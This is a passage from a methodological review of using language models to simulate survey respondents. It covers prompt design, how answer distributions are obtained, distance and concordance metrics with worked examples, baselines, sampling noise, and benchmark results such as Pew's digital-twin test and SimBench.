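Abels and colleagues found that wording had less effect. They tried more than a dozen ways of telling models to answer for a country, including one that began with "predict", and the differences were modest. Their prompts differed from those of Wedgwood and colleagues in several other ways, so it is unclear why the results disagree. Since Claude also showed no difference, a tester should try both forms on a few items for each model before choosing one.

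### Getting a distribution from a model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A tester can read the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the answer options, such as A, B and C, and treat them as the predicted distribution. The tester can also have the model answer many times and count the answers, or have it state a percentage for each option.

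Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared these approaches in an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. One of their tests used a biased coin whose correct probabilities are known. The models' token probabilities were badly wrong, but their answers were much closer when they stated the distribution or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips. They use the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for the difference between what a model can state and what its simulated answers show. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that token probabilities for survey questions usually concentrate on too few options, and uses stated percentages instead.

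Ahnert and colleagues ran a larger comparison, using 10 openly available models to simulate 32 million answers to four surveys of political attitudes in the United States and Germany. They gave the models descriptions of real respondents and tried eight ways of obtaining an answer. Three read token probabilities, three allowed only valid output, and two let the model write freely and then classify its own text. The table shows how much five methods improved on the usual way of reading token probabilities, in standard deviations across all their results. The last column shows how well answers agreed when the researchers reversed the options or labelled them with letters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It covers only the larger models, for which the usual token method scored 0.27.

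| Method | Gain for individual answers | Gain for subgroup distributions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one valid option | 1.54 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Write brief reasons, then choose one option | 1.58 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| State a percentage for every option | 1.44 | 1.43 | 0.60 |
| Write freely, then classify as one option | 1.44 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Write freely, then classify as percentages | 1.27 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

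The methods differ little for individual answers, but stated percentages do clearly better for subgroups. A test could therefore rank the same methods differently depending on whether it scores predictions for individuals or for subgroups. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities, partly because a model may begin its answer with words such as "My answer is" instead of an option. Models that reason at length before answering did not do consistently better. All the models had at most 70 billion parameters, so larger commercial ones may behave differently.

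Gong and colleagues directly compared simulated individuals with stated distributions. For each combination of 84 questions and 20 groups, they asked GPT-4o mini 20 times to answer as a member of the group, and separately asked it for the group's whole distribution of answers. The stated distribution was closer to the real one in 77 percent of the 1,680 cases. The simulated individuals often all gave the same answer, which helped only when the real group was nearly unanimous. But all 20 had the same description, so the study did not test how well simulating people with different backgrounds would work.

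The best method also depends on how the model was trained. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models did better when they stated a distribution, while models trained on data about human behaviour tended to do better when the researchers sampled individual answers. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second with sampled answers and last with stated distributions.

Abels and colleagues used token probabilities and then corrected them. The usual correction flattens the probabilities, but this also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. They prevent that with an extra term:

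qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × e^(β·rₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's probability for option *k*, rₖ is the option's number on the scale and qₖ is the corrected probability. A higher T spreads the answers out, and β takes the value that keeps the average unchanged. The correction brought the spread much closer to that of human answers. The researchers chose T using human answers to the other questions, so the corrected forecast depends on those answers as well as on the model.

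### What to tell the model about respondents

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that predicting individuals' answers from demographic profiles alone remained difficult, even after correcting with human data made the population estimates unbiased. More specific information may help, and two studies from 2026 examined which kind to choose.

Fröhling and colleagues described each respondent to a model using five of that person's other survey answers. They tested six models on 20 questions from each of four American and German surveys. Half were the questions that divided people most, and half were those on which people most agreed. Descriptions worked best when they used the answers that correlated most strongly with the question being predicted in the survey data. Letting the model choose the five answers worked less well, and its choices often changed from one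 run to the next.

Descriptions helped most on divisive questions. Without them, the models did better on questions where most people agree, probably because a default answer already matches the majority. These are group-level results, since the researchers combined the simulated answers before scoring them. To calculate the correlations, the tester also needs human answers to the target question or a similar one. To keep the test fair, those answers should come from different respondents or an earlier survey.

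Abels and colleagues described respondents by their values. They took real respondents' answers to the ten items behind Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map and turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". They then had 12 models answer 35 other questions for 10 countries. The table shows the average error in the predicted country means, as a share of the answer scale's range.

| Information in the prompt | All 10 countries | United Kingdom | Jordan |
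|---|---|---|---|
| A typical human | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.213 |
| Country | 0.154 | 0.117 | 0.170 |
| Demographic description | 0.138 | 0.100 | 0.167 |
| Description of values | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.125 |

The average error on a scale from 1 to 10 fell from about 1.4 points with the country alone to 1.0 with values. Descriptions worked better if they discouraged the model from drawing wider conclusions, for example that someone who disapproves of homosexuality must be conservative about everything. Giving the model the raw survey answers instead of descriptions in sentences worked considerably worse.

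This comparison favours the value descriptions, because they contain real survey answers from the country, while the country prompt contains only its name. Some of the 35 target questions are also close to the ten items in the descriptions. For example, the descriptions cover the importance of God, happiness and signing petitions, and the targets include the importance of religion, life satisfaction and joining demonstrations. The study did not test whether a simple statistical model given the same ten answers would predict the country means equally well. It also does not claim to predict individuals.

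### One item in both forms

The two prompts below use the World Values Survey item on jobs and immigrants. They differ only in whether the model is asked to answer as the person or to predict the person's answer. Both label every point on the scale, because omitting even just the endpoint labels can affect the result.

Persona prompt:

> It is 2018. Answer as a 45-year-old woman who lives in Germany and places herself slightly left of centre in politics. Do you agree that employers should put Germans before immigrants when jobs are scarce? 1 = agree strongly, 2 = agree, 3 = neither agree nor disagree, 4 = disagree, 5 = disagree strongly. Reply with one number.

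Forecasting prompt:

> It is 2018. A 45-year-old woman lives in Germany and places herself slightly left of centre in politics. Predict how she would answer this question: Do you agree that employers should put Germans before immigrants when jobs are scarce? 1 = agree strongly, 2 = agree, 3 = neither agree nor disagree, 4 = disagree, 5 = disagree strongly. Reply with one number.

For a group-level test, the forecasting prompt would describe adults in Germany instead of one woman, and the model would predict the percentage who chose each option, excluding those who gave no answer.

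## Measuring the gap between predicted and real answers

If a model predicts what percentage of German adults will choose each of five options, the tester has to compare five predicted percentages with five real ones. Several formulas reduce the differences to one number, and the choice of formula can change which of two models scores better.

### Comparing two response distributions

*Total variation distance* is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match:

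TVD = ½ × Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of people who chose option *k* and qₖ is the predicted share. The formula halves the sum because every misplaced answer counts twice, once under the correct option and once under the predicted one. The result runs from 0 to 1. It does not depend on the order of the options, so mistaking "agree strongly" for "agree" raises the result as much as mistaking it for "disagree strongly".

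*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ)/2:

JSD = ½ × Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ × Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ)

An option with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum for that distribution. This measure also runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the order of the options. Unlike total variation distance, it gives more weight to errors about rare answers. If 1 percent of people say yes and the model predicts 11 percent, the divergence is 0.037. If 45 percent say yes and the model predicts 55 percent, it is 0.007, although the total variation distance is 0.10 in both cases. Some papers report the square root instead, which would be 0.19 and 0.09 here, so a test report has to state which version it uses.

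*Normalised earth mover's distance* also counts how many steps along the scale the answers have to move:

nEMD = 1/(K − 1) × Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, summed from k = 1 to K − 1

K is the number of options, Pₖ is the share of people who chose option *k* or a lower one, and Qₖ is the predicted share. The distance is 1 if everyone chose one end of the scale and the model predicted that everyone would choose the other. The formula treats all steps between neighbouring options as equally large, and it makes no sense for options without an order, such as a list of parties. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses it, under its other name, Wasserstein distance, only for ordered options and uses total variation distance for the rest.

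Suppose 10, 40, 30 and 20 percent of people choose the four answers on a scale, in that order. The table shows the scores for two models and for a guess of 25 percent for each answer.

| Prediction (%) | TVD | JSD | nEMD | Error in the average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 10, 50, 30, 10 | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.2 points |
| Model B: 10, 40, 40, 10 | 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.1 points |
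| Equal shares: 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.1 points |

Both models misplace 10 percent of the answers. These belong on step 4, but model A puts them on step 2 and model B puts them on step 3. To get the earth mover's distance for model A, the tester adds up the shares from step 1 upward, which gives 10, 50 and 80 percent for the people and 10, 60 and 90 percent for the model. The differences are 0, 10 and 10 points, and their sum divided by three is 6.7 points, or 0.067. For model B the differences are 0, 0 and 10 points, so the distance is half as large. Model A scores slightly better on Jensen-Shannon divergence, because raising a share from 40 to 50 percent is a smaller relative change than raising one from 30 to 40 percent.

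The equal-shares prediction is twice as far from the real answers as model A's by total variation distance, but equally far by earth mover's distance, because all its errors are between neighbouring steps. Comparing only the average answers can miss even more of the error, since the predicted average can be exactly right even when the earth mover's distance is 0.5.

Scores from questions with different numbers of options are hard to combine. Moving 10 percent of answers by one option worsens the score by 0.10 on a yes-or-no question but by only 0.011 on a ten-point scale, so a model can seem to do better just because the questions have more options.

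### Comparing country averages

When a test uses one number per country, such as the average answer or the share who say yes, the simplest measure is the *mean absolute error*:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the real figure for country *i*, yᵢ is the predicted one and *n* is the number of countries. The error is in the same units as the scale, so it is easy to interpret. It does not show whether the predictions are all too high, all too close together or wrong at random. The tester has to rescale items to the same range before averaging the error over them.

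The *correlation across countries* shows whether countries with higher real figures also have higher predictions:

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²)

x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the countries. Adding the same amount to every prediction leaves r unchanged, as does multiplying every prediction by the same positive number. *Lin's concordance coefficient* penalises both:

CCC = 2sₓᵧ / (sₓ² + sᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

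sₓ² and sᵧ² are the variances of the real and predicted figures, and sₓᵧ is their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their own averages. The coefficient is 1 only if every prediction is exactly right.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | MAE | r | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real share who say yes | 20% | 50% | 80% | | | |
| Compressed predictions | 40% | 50% | 60% | 13.3 points | 1 | 0.60 |
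| Shifted predictions | 35% | 65% | 95% | 15 points | 1 | 0.84 |
| 50 percent everywhere | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20 points | undefined | 0 |

The compressed and shifted predictions both correlate perfectly with the real shares. The compressed ones reduce the gap between countries 1 and 3 from 60 points to 20, and the shifted ones are 15 points too high in every country. The compressed predictions have a slightly lower mean absolute error, but the shifted ones have a clearly higher Lin's coefficient. The shifted predictions also show exactly how much the countries differ, and they are easier to correct, because a real survey in one country would reveal the 15 points to subtract from all three.

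Lin's concordance coefficient equals the correlation r multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the level and spread of the predictions move away from the real ones. Wang calculated both parts for a small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on 42 items from the European Social Survey. The median correlation across 30 countries was 0.44, which would look moderately good on its own, but the median concordance was only 0.04. The predicted averages typically varied between countries only 28 percent as much as the real ones and were off by 1.13 scale points. These errors lowered the concordance to 87 percent below what the correlation would have allowed.

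A low concordance coefficient needs further checking because it combines errors in order, spread and level without showing which one occurred. The coefficient also depends on how much the real answers differ between countries. An error of 5 points in every country barely lowers the score if real shares range from 20 to 80 percent, but produces a very low score if they range from 48 to 52 percent.

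### Why pooling items inflates a correlation

Many papers calculate one correlation over all combinations of country and item, which can make a model look far better than it is. Suppose three countries have real averages of 5, 6 and 7 on an item scored from 0 to 10, and of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 on an item scored from 1 to 5. A model predicts 7, 6 and 5 for the first item and 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0 for the second, so it gets the order backwards on both. The correlation is −1 for each item. Over all six pairs of numbers it is 0.82, because the real and predicted averages are both high on the long scale and low on the short one.

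Wang's pooled correlation over 1,260 combinations of country and item was also 0.82, while the median correlation for single items was 0.44. The model ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 items, which the pooled correlation did not show. Correlating one country's 42 real averages with its 42 predicted averages has the same weakness. These correlations ranged from 0.69 for Bulgaria to 0.91 for Finland, despite the 11 backwards rankings.

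Rescaling all items to run from 0 to 1 does not fully solve the problem, since people agree with some statements far more than with others whatever the scale. A tester should calculate the correlation separately for each item, then report the median and how many are negative. If a single pooled correlation is necessary, the tester can first subtract each item's average across countries, separately for the real figures and the predictions.

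### Population Fidelity

Distances between distributions have a similar weakness when a test covers many subgroups. The average distance can be small even if the predictions contain no information about how the groups differ. The framework in *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, September 2026) therefore scores three things separately.

*Accuracy* is 1 minus the average earth mover's distance between the predicted and real distributions of each group.

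*Adaptability* measures how closely the predicted variation between groups matches the real variation. The tester calculates the distance between every pair of groups in the survey and takes the median, then does the same with the predictions. Dividing the predicted median by the real one gives a ratio A, and the score is A or 1/A, whichever is smaller. A model scores 0.5 if its median is half or twice the real one.

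*Structure* measures whether the predictions vary between the right groups. It is the rank correlation between the two lists of pairwise distances between groups, so it is high if groups that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the predictions. Negative correlations count as zero.

The overall score is the geometric mean:

PFS = (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3)

An example from the paper shows why accuracy is not enough. Three groups have average attitudes of 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Three sets of predictions each reproduce the whole population's distribution exactly.

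| Predictions | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | PFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same distribution for every group | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups in the right order but too far apart | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Two groups swapped | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For their main test, da Silva and colleagues reused the design of *Machine Bias* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025). That design takes World Values Survey answers on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust from three waves in Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States, and divides respondents into up to 687 groups by country, wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and six open models with about 2 to 31 billion parameters. The test covered 164 combinations of model version, question and method, counting fine-tuned versions, older reference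 results and two ways of obtaining answers.

Median accuracy was about 0.83 and median structure about 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of the 164 combinations, and adaptability was the lowest in the other five. A baseline that gave every group the average distribution of all groups had an accuracy between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 combinations.

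*Machine Bias* had mainly attributed the gap to too little variation between groups. Of 52 combinations with models without extra training, excluding the older references, 43 showed too little variation. The other nine showed too much, and the structure correlation exceeded 0.1 in only one of them. Making a model respond more strongly to demographic descriptions would therefore not be enough, because the differences would mostly be between the wrong groups.

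Sampling error in the survey partly explains the low structure scores. The groups have about 39 respondents on average, and some have only 20. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, two random samples of 39 people from the same population differ by about 9 percentage points on average. No model could predict such differences, so even a perfect forecast would not reach a structure score of 1, and its variation would look too small. Still, GPT-5.6 Terra's overall score of 0.73 on religious attendance requires a structure score of at least 0.38, so a score much higher than 0.06 is possible on at least one question. GPT-5.6 Terra also had a higher overall score than an older OpenAI model on three of the four questions, though the two models differ in too many ways to attribute this to any one change.

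The geometric mean is strict because it gives zero to any model that predicts the same distribution for every group, even if the national figure is perfect. With an ordinary average, the mean overall score would have been 0.45 instead of 0.24. This strictness suits a test of whether simulated respondents can replace a sample in research on group differences. For a national forecast, a better measure is the distance between the overall distributions, which da Silva and colleagues report separately as *center alignment*.

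### What cultural fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. To test whether it helps, da Silva and colleagues applied a published method, CultureLLM, to the six open models, once for Germany and once for Mexico. Each example named the country, asked a World Values Survey question or a paraphrase of one, and gave a target answer based on that country's combined survey results. None of the four test questions appeared in the training examples. They compared each fine-tuned model with its original on the four questions, using two methods, for a total of 48 comparisons per country.

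Fine-tuning for Germany raised the overall score in 21 comparisons and lowered it in 23, with an average change of −0.024. Fine-tuning for Mexico raised it in 19 and lowered it in 23, with an average change of −0.014. Within Mexico, the models' overall distribution moved 0.038 closer to the real one, which would be a success if only the national distribution were tested, but the score for differences between Mexican groups fell slightly, by 0.010.

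The method made the groups within each country more alike. Median adaptability fell from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico, while structure barely changed. This is expected, because the training examples contain a typical answer for the country and no information about who deviates from it. Training on whole distributions may work better. The researchers trained one small model this way, and it kept more of the variation and structure than the CultureLLM versions did, but the comparison was not controlled.

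### How answers to different questions go together

Population Fidelity scores each question separately, so a model could do well on every question and still combine opinions in ways real populations do not. For example, it might correctly predict the level of support for two policies but miss that groups who favour one tend to oppose the other.

Williams and colleagues tested this on 193 World Values Survey questions and ten overlapping groups, such as women, Germans, conservatives and people over 45. They compared two ways of making Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, answer for a group. The first was a persona prompt, and the second was OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 versions that were each fine-tuned on Reddit posts from a forum for one group. Every version answered each question 500 times.

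The researchers calculated each group's average answer to the 175 questions with ordered options. For every pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages across the ten groups. For instance, if groups that attach more importance to family also show more respect for authority, that pair has a positive correlation. They did this for both the real and the simulated answers, and the final score is the correlation between the two resulting lists of correlations.

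OpinionGPT's response distributions were closer to the real ones than the persona prompts' were for eight of the ten groups. On the relations between questions, however, OpinionGPT scored 0.09 and the persona prompts scored 0.16. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, OpinionGPT fell to −0.02 and the persona prompts rose to 0.24. To find a floor for these scores, they shuffled the groups' real averages separately for each question, which destroys the relations between questions, and got about 0. To find a ceiling, they compared random halves of the real respondents and got 0.999, so noise in the survey does not explain the models' low scores.

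The reversal between the two methods is good evidence that close distributions don't guarantee realistic combinations of opinions. The low scores are weaker evidence about current systems, since Phi-3 Mini is small and unreliable. Reversing the order of the answer options moved its average answers by about a fifth of the scale, an effect the researchers reduced by using each order half the time.

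The score also describes groups, not individuals. As with Robinson's census figures, two opinions can be correlated across group averages without being correlated among individuals. Testing for correlations among individuals would require the model to answer all the questions as the same simulated person, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Williams and colleagues suggest this as an extension.

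### Baselines and the data behind them

A distance of 0.10 may be excellent or useless, depending on how well a simple rule would have predicted the same answers. Most of these rules use human answers that the language model did not receive, so a test report should state which answers each rule used.

| Baseline | What it predicts | Human data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | An equal share for every option | None |
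| National figure | The country's overall distribution for each of its subgroups | The national result for the same item in the same survey |
| Neighbouring countries | The average of other countries in the region | Their results for the same item |
| Last wave carried forward | The previous result for the same country or subgroup | Earlier answers to the same item |
| Item mean | The average answer for every person | Other people's answers to the same item |

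A model that is less accurate than the uniform guess is worse than no forecast. Doing worse than one of the other baselines is harder to interpret. A model given only a country's name may be less accurate than the average of neighbouring countries and still provide some information about the country. But a researcher who already has the neighbours' survey results would have no reason to use it. This was the situation in Wang's study, where the neighbours' average gave more accurate country levels than every version of the models. In a region without surveys, there is no neighbours' average to use, and the model might be the best option.

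The tester can make the comparison fairer by giving the model the same data. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, does this by giving his model the national distribution and having it predict how a subgroup departs from it. The model was fine-tuned on published results from about 40 European countries. Imam also gave two Claude models from Anthropic the same input. A model that beats the national figure must have added correct information about the subgroup. Imam founded the company that sells the fine-tuned model. He has not disclosed its training data, so others cannot fully reproduce his results.

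He also uses two stronger baselines. One adds the subgroup's last known gap to the current national figure. If 55 percent of young people and 48 percent of the country said yes in the last wave, and the national figure is now 52 percent, it predicts 59 percent for young people. On a set of newer survey releases, this baseline was more accurate than his model. The other baseline is a statistical model that adds the subgroup's typical gap on earlier questions with the same answer format to the national figure. It doesn't need previous answers to the same question, so it also works for new questions.

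For individual predictions, the best uninformed guess depends on the measure. The item mean gives the smallest mean squared error, the median gives the smallest mean absolute error, and the most common answer gives the most exact matches. Suppose 70 percent of people answer 1 and 30 percent answer 5. Predicting the mean of 2.2 for everyone gives a mean absolute error of 1.68 points, while predicting 1 for everyone gives 1.2. A model with an error of 1.5 could therefore beat the item mean without using any information about the individuals.

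The baseline should exclude the answers of the person or group being predicted, though this makes little difference in large samples. When da Silva and colleagues left each group out of the average used to predict it, the baseline's accuracy changed by less than 0.0003 for the full set of groups.

A relative score makes the comparison with a baseline explicit:

relative score = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

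The score compares a model's error with a baseline's. It is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for a tie and negative if the baseline is better. In the first worked example, models A and B each score 0.5 when error is measured by total variation distance and the baseline gives every answer an equal share. In the Population Fidelity test, where the baseline was the average distribution of all groups, the median score was −0.56, so the typical error was 56 percent larger than the baseline's. In 52 of the 164 combinations, the model's error was more than twice the baseline's.

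### Sampling noise in the survey

Because of sampling error, even a perfect forecast will seem slightly wrong. For a simple random sample of *n* people, its expected total variation distance is roughly:

0.4 × Σ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n)

With the distribution in the first worked example, this is 0.02 for 1,000 respondents, 0.07 for 100 and 0.10 for 42. With only 42 respondents, a perfect forecast could therefore appear as far off as model A's or B's. For a weighted survey, *n* should be the effective sample size.

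The tester can also estimate the noise by splitting the respondents into random halves and measuring the distance between the two halves' answers. This distance is about twice the error of a perfect forecast scored against the full sample, because both halves are noisy and each has only half the people. Noise matters less for national averages. In Wang's data, which had 685 respondents per country, the country averages from two random halves had a median correlation of 0.98.

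Another solution is to score only the subgroup differences that are too large to be noise. Imam counts a difference between a subgroup's share and the national share p₀ only if it exceeds:

1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

For a national share of 50 percent and a subgroup of 100 people, the threshold is about 10 percentage points. He then reports how often the model predicted a difference in the right direction. About 5 percent of subgroups with no real difference will still pass the threshold by chance. A model can also get the direction right while badly misjudging the size of the difference.

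### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so running the same test twice gives different results. Wang ran one condition twice without changing anything, and the correlation across countries changed by a median of 0.06 per item and by as much as 0.19. He therefore treats effects smaller than 0.06 as indistinguishable from noise.

Some scores vary more than others between repeated runs. When da Silva and colleagues ran their fine-tuning comparisons three times, the change in center alignment for a single model and question was stable to within 0.005. The change in the overall fidelity score had a margin of error of 0.07 for Germany and 0.11 for Mexico, several times the average effect of fine-tuning. A single comparison within one country is therefore weak evidence of whether fine-tuning helped.

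Changes in software can also affect the measured error. The same researchers repeated an older test of Mixtral, an open model, using a compressed copy and different software. When the model wrote out its answers, the average error fell by 0.135 on trust and rose by 0.052 on religious attendance. They could not tell how much of this was due to the compression, the software or chance, so a tester should record all the settings and keep the original answers.

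### Intervals that resample whole questions

A test can contain many thousands of scores but far fewer questions. Imam's main test has 114,729 predicted distributions from 278 questions, or about 413 per question. If a model misunderstands one question, it will probably be wrong for most subgroups. If errors on the same question correlate at only 0.1, the scores are equivalent to about 114,729 / (1 + 412 × 0.1), or 2,700, independent scores, and a confidence interval that treats every score as independent is about 6.5 times too narrow.

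Imam avoids this by using a bootstrap to estimate uncertainty. He draws 278 questions at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the scores for each question drawn, and recalculates the average. He repeats this 2,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the resulting averages.

His model's average total variation distance was 0.0449, with an interval from 0.0378 to 0.0552, while the statistical baseline's was 0.0509. When he calculated the difference between them in each draw, the interval ran from 0.0041 to 0.0079 in the model's favour. This interval excludes zero even though the baseline's average lies inside the model's interval, because questions that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. A tester who compares two predictors on the same questions should report the interval for the difference instead of checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

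An interval covers only the kind of variation that the tester resampled. Williams and colleagues resampled the 500 generated answers to each question and got a narrow interval of 0.15 to 0.17 for persona prompts. More answers from the same model would therefore hardly change the score, but another set of questions, groups or prompts might. To estimate how results would differ in other countries, the tester has to resample whole countries rather than questions, or whole regions if neighbouring countries tend to have similar errors. Closely related questions should also be resampled together. For example, Wang's 42 items include seven about trust in institutions, and a model that gets one of them right will probably do well on the others.

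## How closely models match national and subgroup surveys

Models misplace about 5 percent of a group's answers in some published tests and a quarter or more in others. Much of this difference comes from the task and the information the model received, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing both.

### Pew's simulated American public

In September 2026, Pew Research Center published one of the most thorough tests of a language model as a replacement for a national poll. Pew repeated three surveys from early 2026 with digital twins of the real respondents. The January survey was mostly about the Trump administration, the March one about international affairs and the US Constitution, and the April one about politics, military action in Iran and sleep.

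The twins had much more information than a typical silicon sample. Each prompt contained the person's demographic traits, religious attendance and past votes, and 71 variables from a political survey the person took in 2025. It also contained an "expert reflection", a list of inferences about the person that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 drew from the profile. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the questions one at a time, in the order the person had seen them, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Pew began the March and April simulations the day after each survey closed, so the model could not repeat published results.

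Across the three surveys, Pew Research Center found an average difference of 12.4 percentage points between the simulated and real results. It was 14.7 points in March and about 11 points in the other two months.

| Group | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All adults | 12.4 |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 16.1 |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 13.6 |
| Black adults | 15.1 |
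| Hispanic adults | 13.9 |
| Asian adults | 13.5 |
| White adults | 12.5 |
| High school education or less | 13.6 |
| College graduates | 11.9 |

Sampling error explains very little of the difference between the twins' answers and the real survey. Two ordinary polls differ partly because they reach different people, but each twin represented someone who had answered the real survey, so perfect twins would have shown a difference close to zero. Mistakes about individuals cancel out less in small groups, which may have slightly raised the figure for Black adults. But Republicans and people who lean Republican make up nearly half the public, so group size cannot explain their 16.1-point difference.

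### Too little disagreement

Pew Research Center found that 47 percent of the questions had at least one answer option that no twin chose. This did not happen on any question in the human surveys. The twins' answers were often concentrated on one option. For example, 88 percent of the twins said that India had been getting stronger in recent years, compared with 30 percent of real Americans.

The table compares the twins with a simple baseline, equal shares for every option. The distances follow from Pew's percentages.

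| Question | Real answers (%) | Twins' answers (%) | TVD, twins | TVD, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, from legal in all cases to illegal in all cases | 23, 37, 28, 11 | 13, 49, 37, 0 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Republicans' opinion of Israel, from very favourable to very unfavourable | 20, 38, 27, 14 | 18, 77, 4, 0 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Trouble falling asleep, from every day to never | 6, 14, 36, 33, 10 | 0, 1, 77, 21, 0 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
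| Hours of sleep: up to 4, 5 to 6, 7 to 9, 10 or more | 5, 39, 54, 2 | 0, 69, 31, 0 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

On three of the four questions, guessing an equal share for each answer option would have come closer to the real answers than the twins did. Pew chose these questions to illustrate errors, so they don't show how often this happens.

The twins were also too rarely unsure. Pew Research Center found that on opinion questions that offered "not sure", twins chose it 4 percent of the time and people 16 percent, although the prompt explained that not knowing about some topics was realistic. On 13 factual questions, people answered correctly about half the time and twins about 80 percent. For example, 98 percent of twins but only 52 percent of people correctly answered that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press. Twins that didn't answer correctly nearly always chose "not sure", so the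 simulation also missed the mistaken beliefs that a real poll can reveal.

Other errors followed stereotypes. In the simulation, 97 percent of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 42 percent in reality. Among other adults, the simulated share was 22 percent and the real share was 25 percent. If Hispanic adults are about 17 percent of the population, the national figure would be 35 percent in the simulation and 28 percent in reality, so a 55-point error for Hispanic adults would appear as a 7-point error for the country.

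### A different model gives a different public

Pew Research Center also ran the January survey with GPT-5.1, which had an average error of 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Opus. GPT-5.1 gave too many answers at the ends of the scales, while Opus gave too many in the middle. For example, 65 percent of people who voted for Trump in 2024 approved of him very strongly, but the share was 46 percent among Opus's twins and 88 percent among GPT-5.1's. The real share dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country was 69 percent. Opus came within a point of that, but all of GPT-5.1's twins were dissatisfied.

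On abortion, the Opus and GPT-5.1 simulations are about equally far from the real distribution of answers, with total variation distances of 0.21 and 0.20. But 62 percent of the Opus twins wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, close to the real 60 percent, while only 48 percent of the GPT-5.1 twins did. A simulated poll could therefore get the majority wrong because of the model used, and the total variation distance would not show it. Testers who care about the majority have to score it separately.

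### Scores on SimBench

Pew tested one country and one way of simulating it. SimBench, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues built from 20 datasets, applies one score to many kinds of question. The score is the relative score from the previous section multiplied by 100. It measures error by total variation distance, and its baseline gives every answer option an equal share. SimBench averages the baseline's error over the whole dataset, because that error is zero on any question where people split evenly, and the score would otherwise require dividing by it.

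Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8, which means that its error was about 59 percent of the error from predicting equal shares. If equal shares miss by 0.20, for instance, the model misses by about 0.12. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored between 34 and 35. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which is worse than predicting equal shares. The leading models in this test date from early 2025, so the scores do not show how well current models would do.

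Larger models generally scored higher, but more reasoning before answering made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason first.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree, but lowered them where opinion is most divided. The effect reversed at about the level of disagreement found when four options receive 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent of the answers. They attribute the loss to training that rewards a single best response. However, they read the base models' token probabilities but had the instruction-trained models state percentages, so part of the difference may come from how they obtained the answers.

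Across eight models, scores on SimBench correlated at 0.94 (95 percent confidence interval about 0.70 to 0.99) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects, and at 0.48 (about −0.34 to 0.88) with scores on competition mathematics. The link with broad knowledge is well supported, but with so few models it is less certain that the link with mathematical skill is weaker.

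### Results outside Europe and North America

On SimBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on questions from Pew's American surveys, 47.8 on the Afrobarometer, which covers African countries, 44.5 on the European Social Survey, and 19.6 on the Latinobarómetro, which covers Latin America. GPT-4.1 scored only 2.2 on the Latinobarómetro. Scores do not simply decline outside the West, since Claude scored slightly higher on the African survey than on the European one. But these scores are based on the combined answers of everyone in a dataset, so a model could do well on the Afrobarometer by predicting the average across dozens of countries, without any information about how Kenyans differ from Nigerians.

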